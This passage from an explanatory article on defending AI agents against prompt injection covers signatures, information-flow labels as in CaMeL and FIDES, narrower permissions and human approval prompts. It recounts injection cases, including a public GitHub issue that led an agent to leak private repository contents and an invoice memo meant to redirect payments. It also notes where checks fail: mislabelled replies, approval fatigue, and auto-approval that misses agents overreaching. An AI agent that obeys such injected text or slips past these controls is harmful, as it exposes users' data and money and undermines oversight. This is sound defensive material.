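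Trusted people also pass on text that they didn't write. In Anthropic's test, the hostile prompt reached Claude Code through a real employee. The researchers later posted the prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. A signature would have confirmed that a trusted colleague posted the message, but not that the prompt in it was safe for those agents to read. Similarly, pay.example's signature on an invoice record doesn't show that a supplier's memo in the record is safe.

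Signatures would be useful only if they identified the author of each piece of text and something other than the model limited what that text could make the agent do.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and checking them before each action. One label lists who may read a value and another lists who influenced it. If the agent combines values a and b, the result gets

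readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

writers(result) = writers(a) ∪ writers(b)

Only people who may read both values may read the result, and everyone who influenced either value counts as having influenced it.

In the GitHub attack, only the owner may read the private README files, so only the owner may read any text based on them. The host application would therefore block a public pull request containing such text, however persuasive the issue was. For the purchasing agent, the company could require that only the finance department has influenced the account number in a payment. An account number taken from an invoice would fail this test because the sender of the invoice wrote it.

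CaMeL, a design by Google researchers, also limits which steps untrusted text can add. One model writes a plan from the user's request before it sees any untrusted data. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts the values the plan needs from replies and documents. Ordinary code then runs the plan and checks the labels before each tool call. If the user asked for a summary of the open issues, the attacker's issue could distort the summary but couldn't add a step that reads private repositories.

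This suits tasks whose steps are clear at the start. It works less well when the user asks the agent to do whatever a support ticket requests, because the ticket then has to influence the plan.

Labels can also be wrong. Aun and colleagues explain that CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, label a tool's reply mainly by which tool sent it and what the agent gave it in that call. If the tool secretly kept data from an earlier call, the label may not reflect that data. In one of their tests, CaMeL labelled such a reply as public.

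Day-to-day use is probably a bigger obstacle. Someone has to decide who may read each kind of data and keep those decisions up to date. The labels also spread. If an agent summarises 50 documents and one is confidential, the whole summary is labelled confidential, even if it contains nothing from that document. Staff who are repeatedly blocked by these labels will ask for exceptions, and each exception gives an attacker another possible route.

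### Narrower permissions

A simpler approach is to give the agent less access. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, with the rule enforced outside the model. Under this rule, the agent in the demonstration couldn't have opened the private repositories after reading the public issue. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but a developer could write this one in a few lines.

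The rule stops this particular leak but also prevents legitimate work that involves two repositories, such as updating a program and its separate documentation. It doesn't stop an injection from damaging the one repository the agent can use. Read-only access prevents that damage, and Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one with write access. The purchasing agent can't be read-only because it has to pay people, so it relies on a tool list that leaves out change_payee.

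### Asking a person

Asking a person to confirm actions works best when it is rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users paid less attention to each permission prompt as the number of prompts grew. Users approved about 93% of prompts, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show that people were careless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted the agent more often.

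Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84% by letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox that blocks network access by default. Claude Code's later auto mode uses software to approve safe actions, but it misses about 17% of the cases in which the agent does more than it should. Google designed Gemini to ask for explicit confirmation before high-impact actions, and a separate agent evaluates each proposed action.

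The purchasing agent's company can use its check of account numbers against the finance department's records to decide which payments need a person's approval. Payments to a supplier's usual account, within the usual range, could go through without approval. For any new account number, someone in the finance department would compare the old and new numbers and call the supplier on a phone number already on file before approving it. That might take ten minutes, but it would seldom be needed because suppliers rarely change banks.
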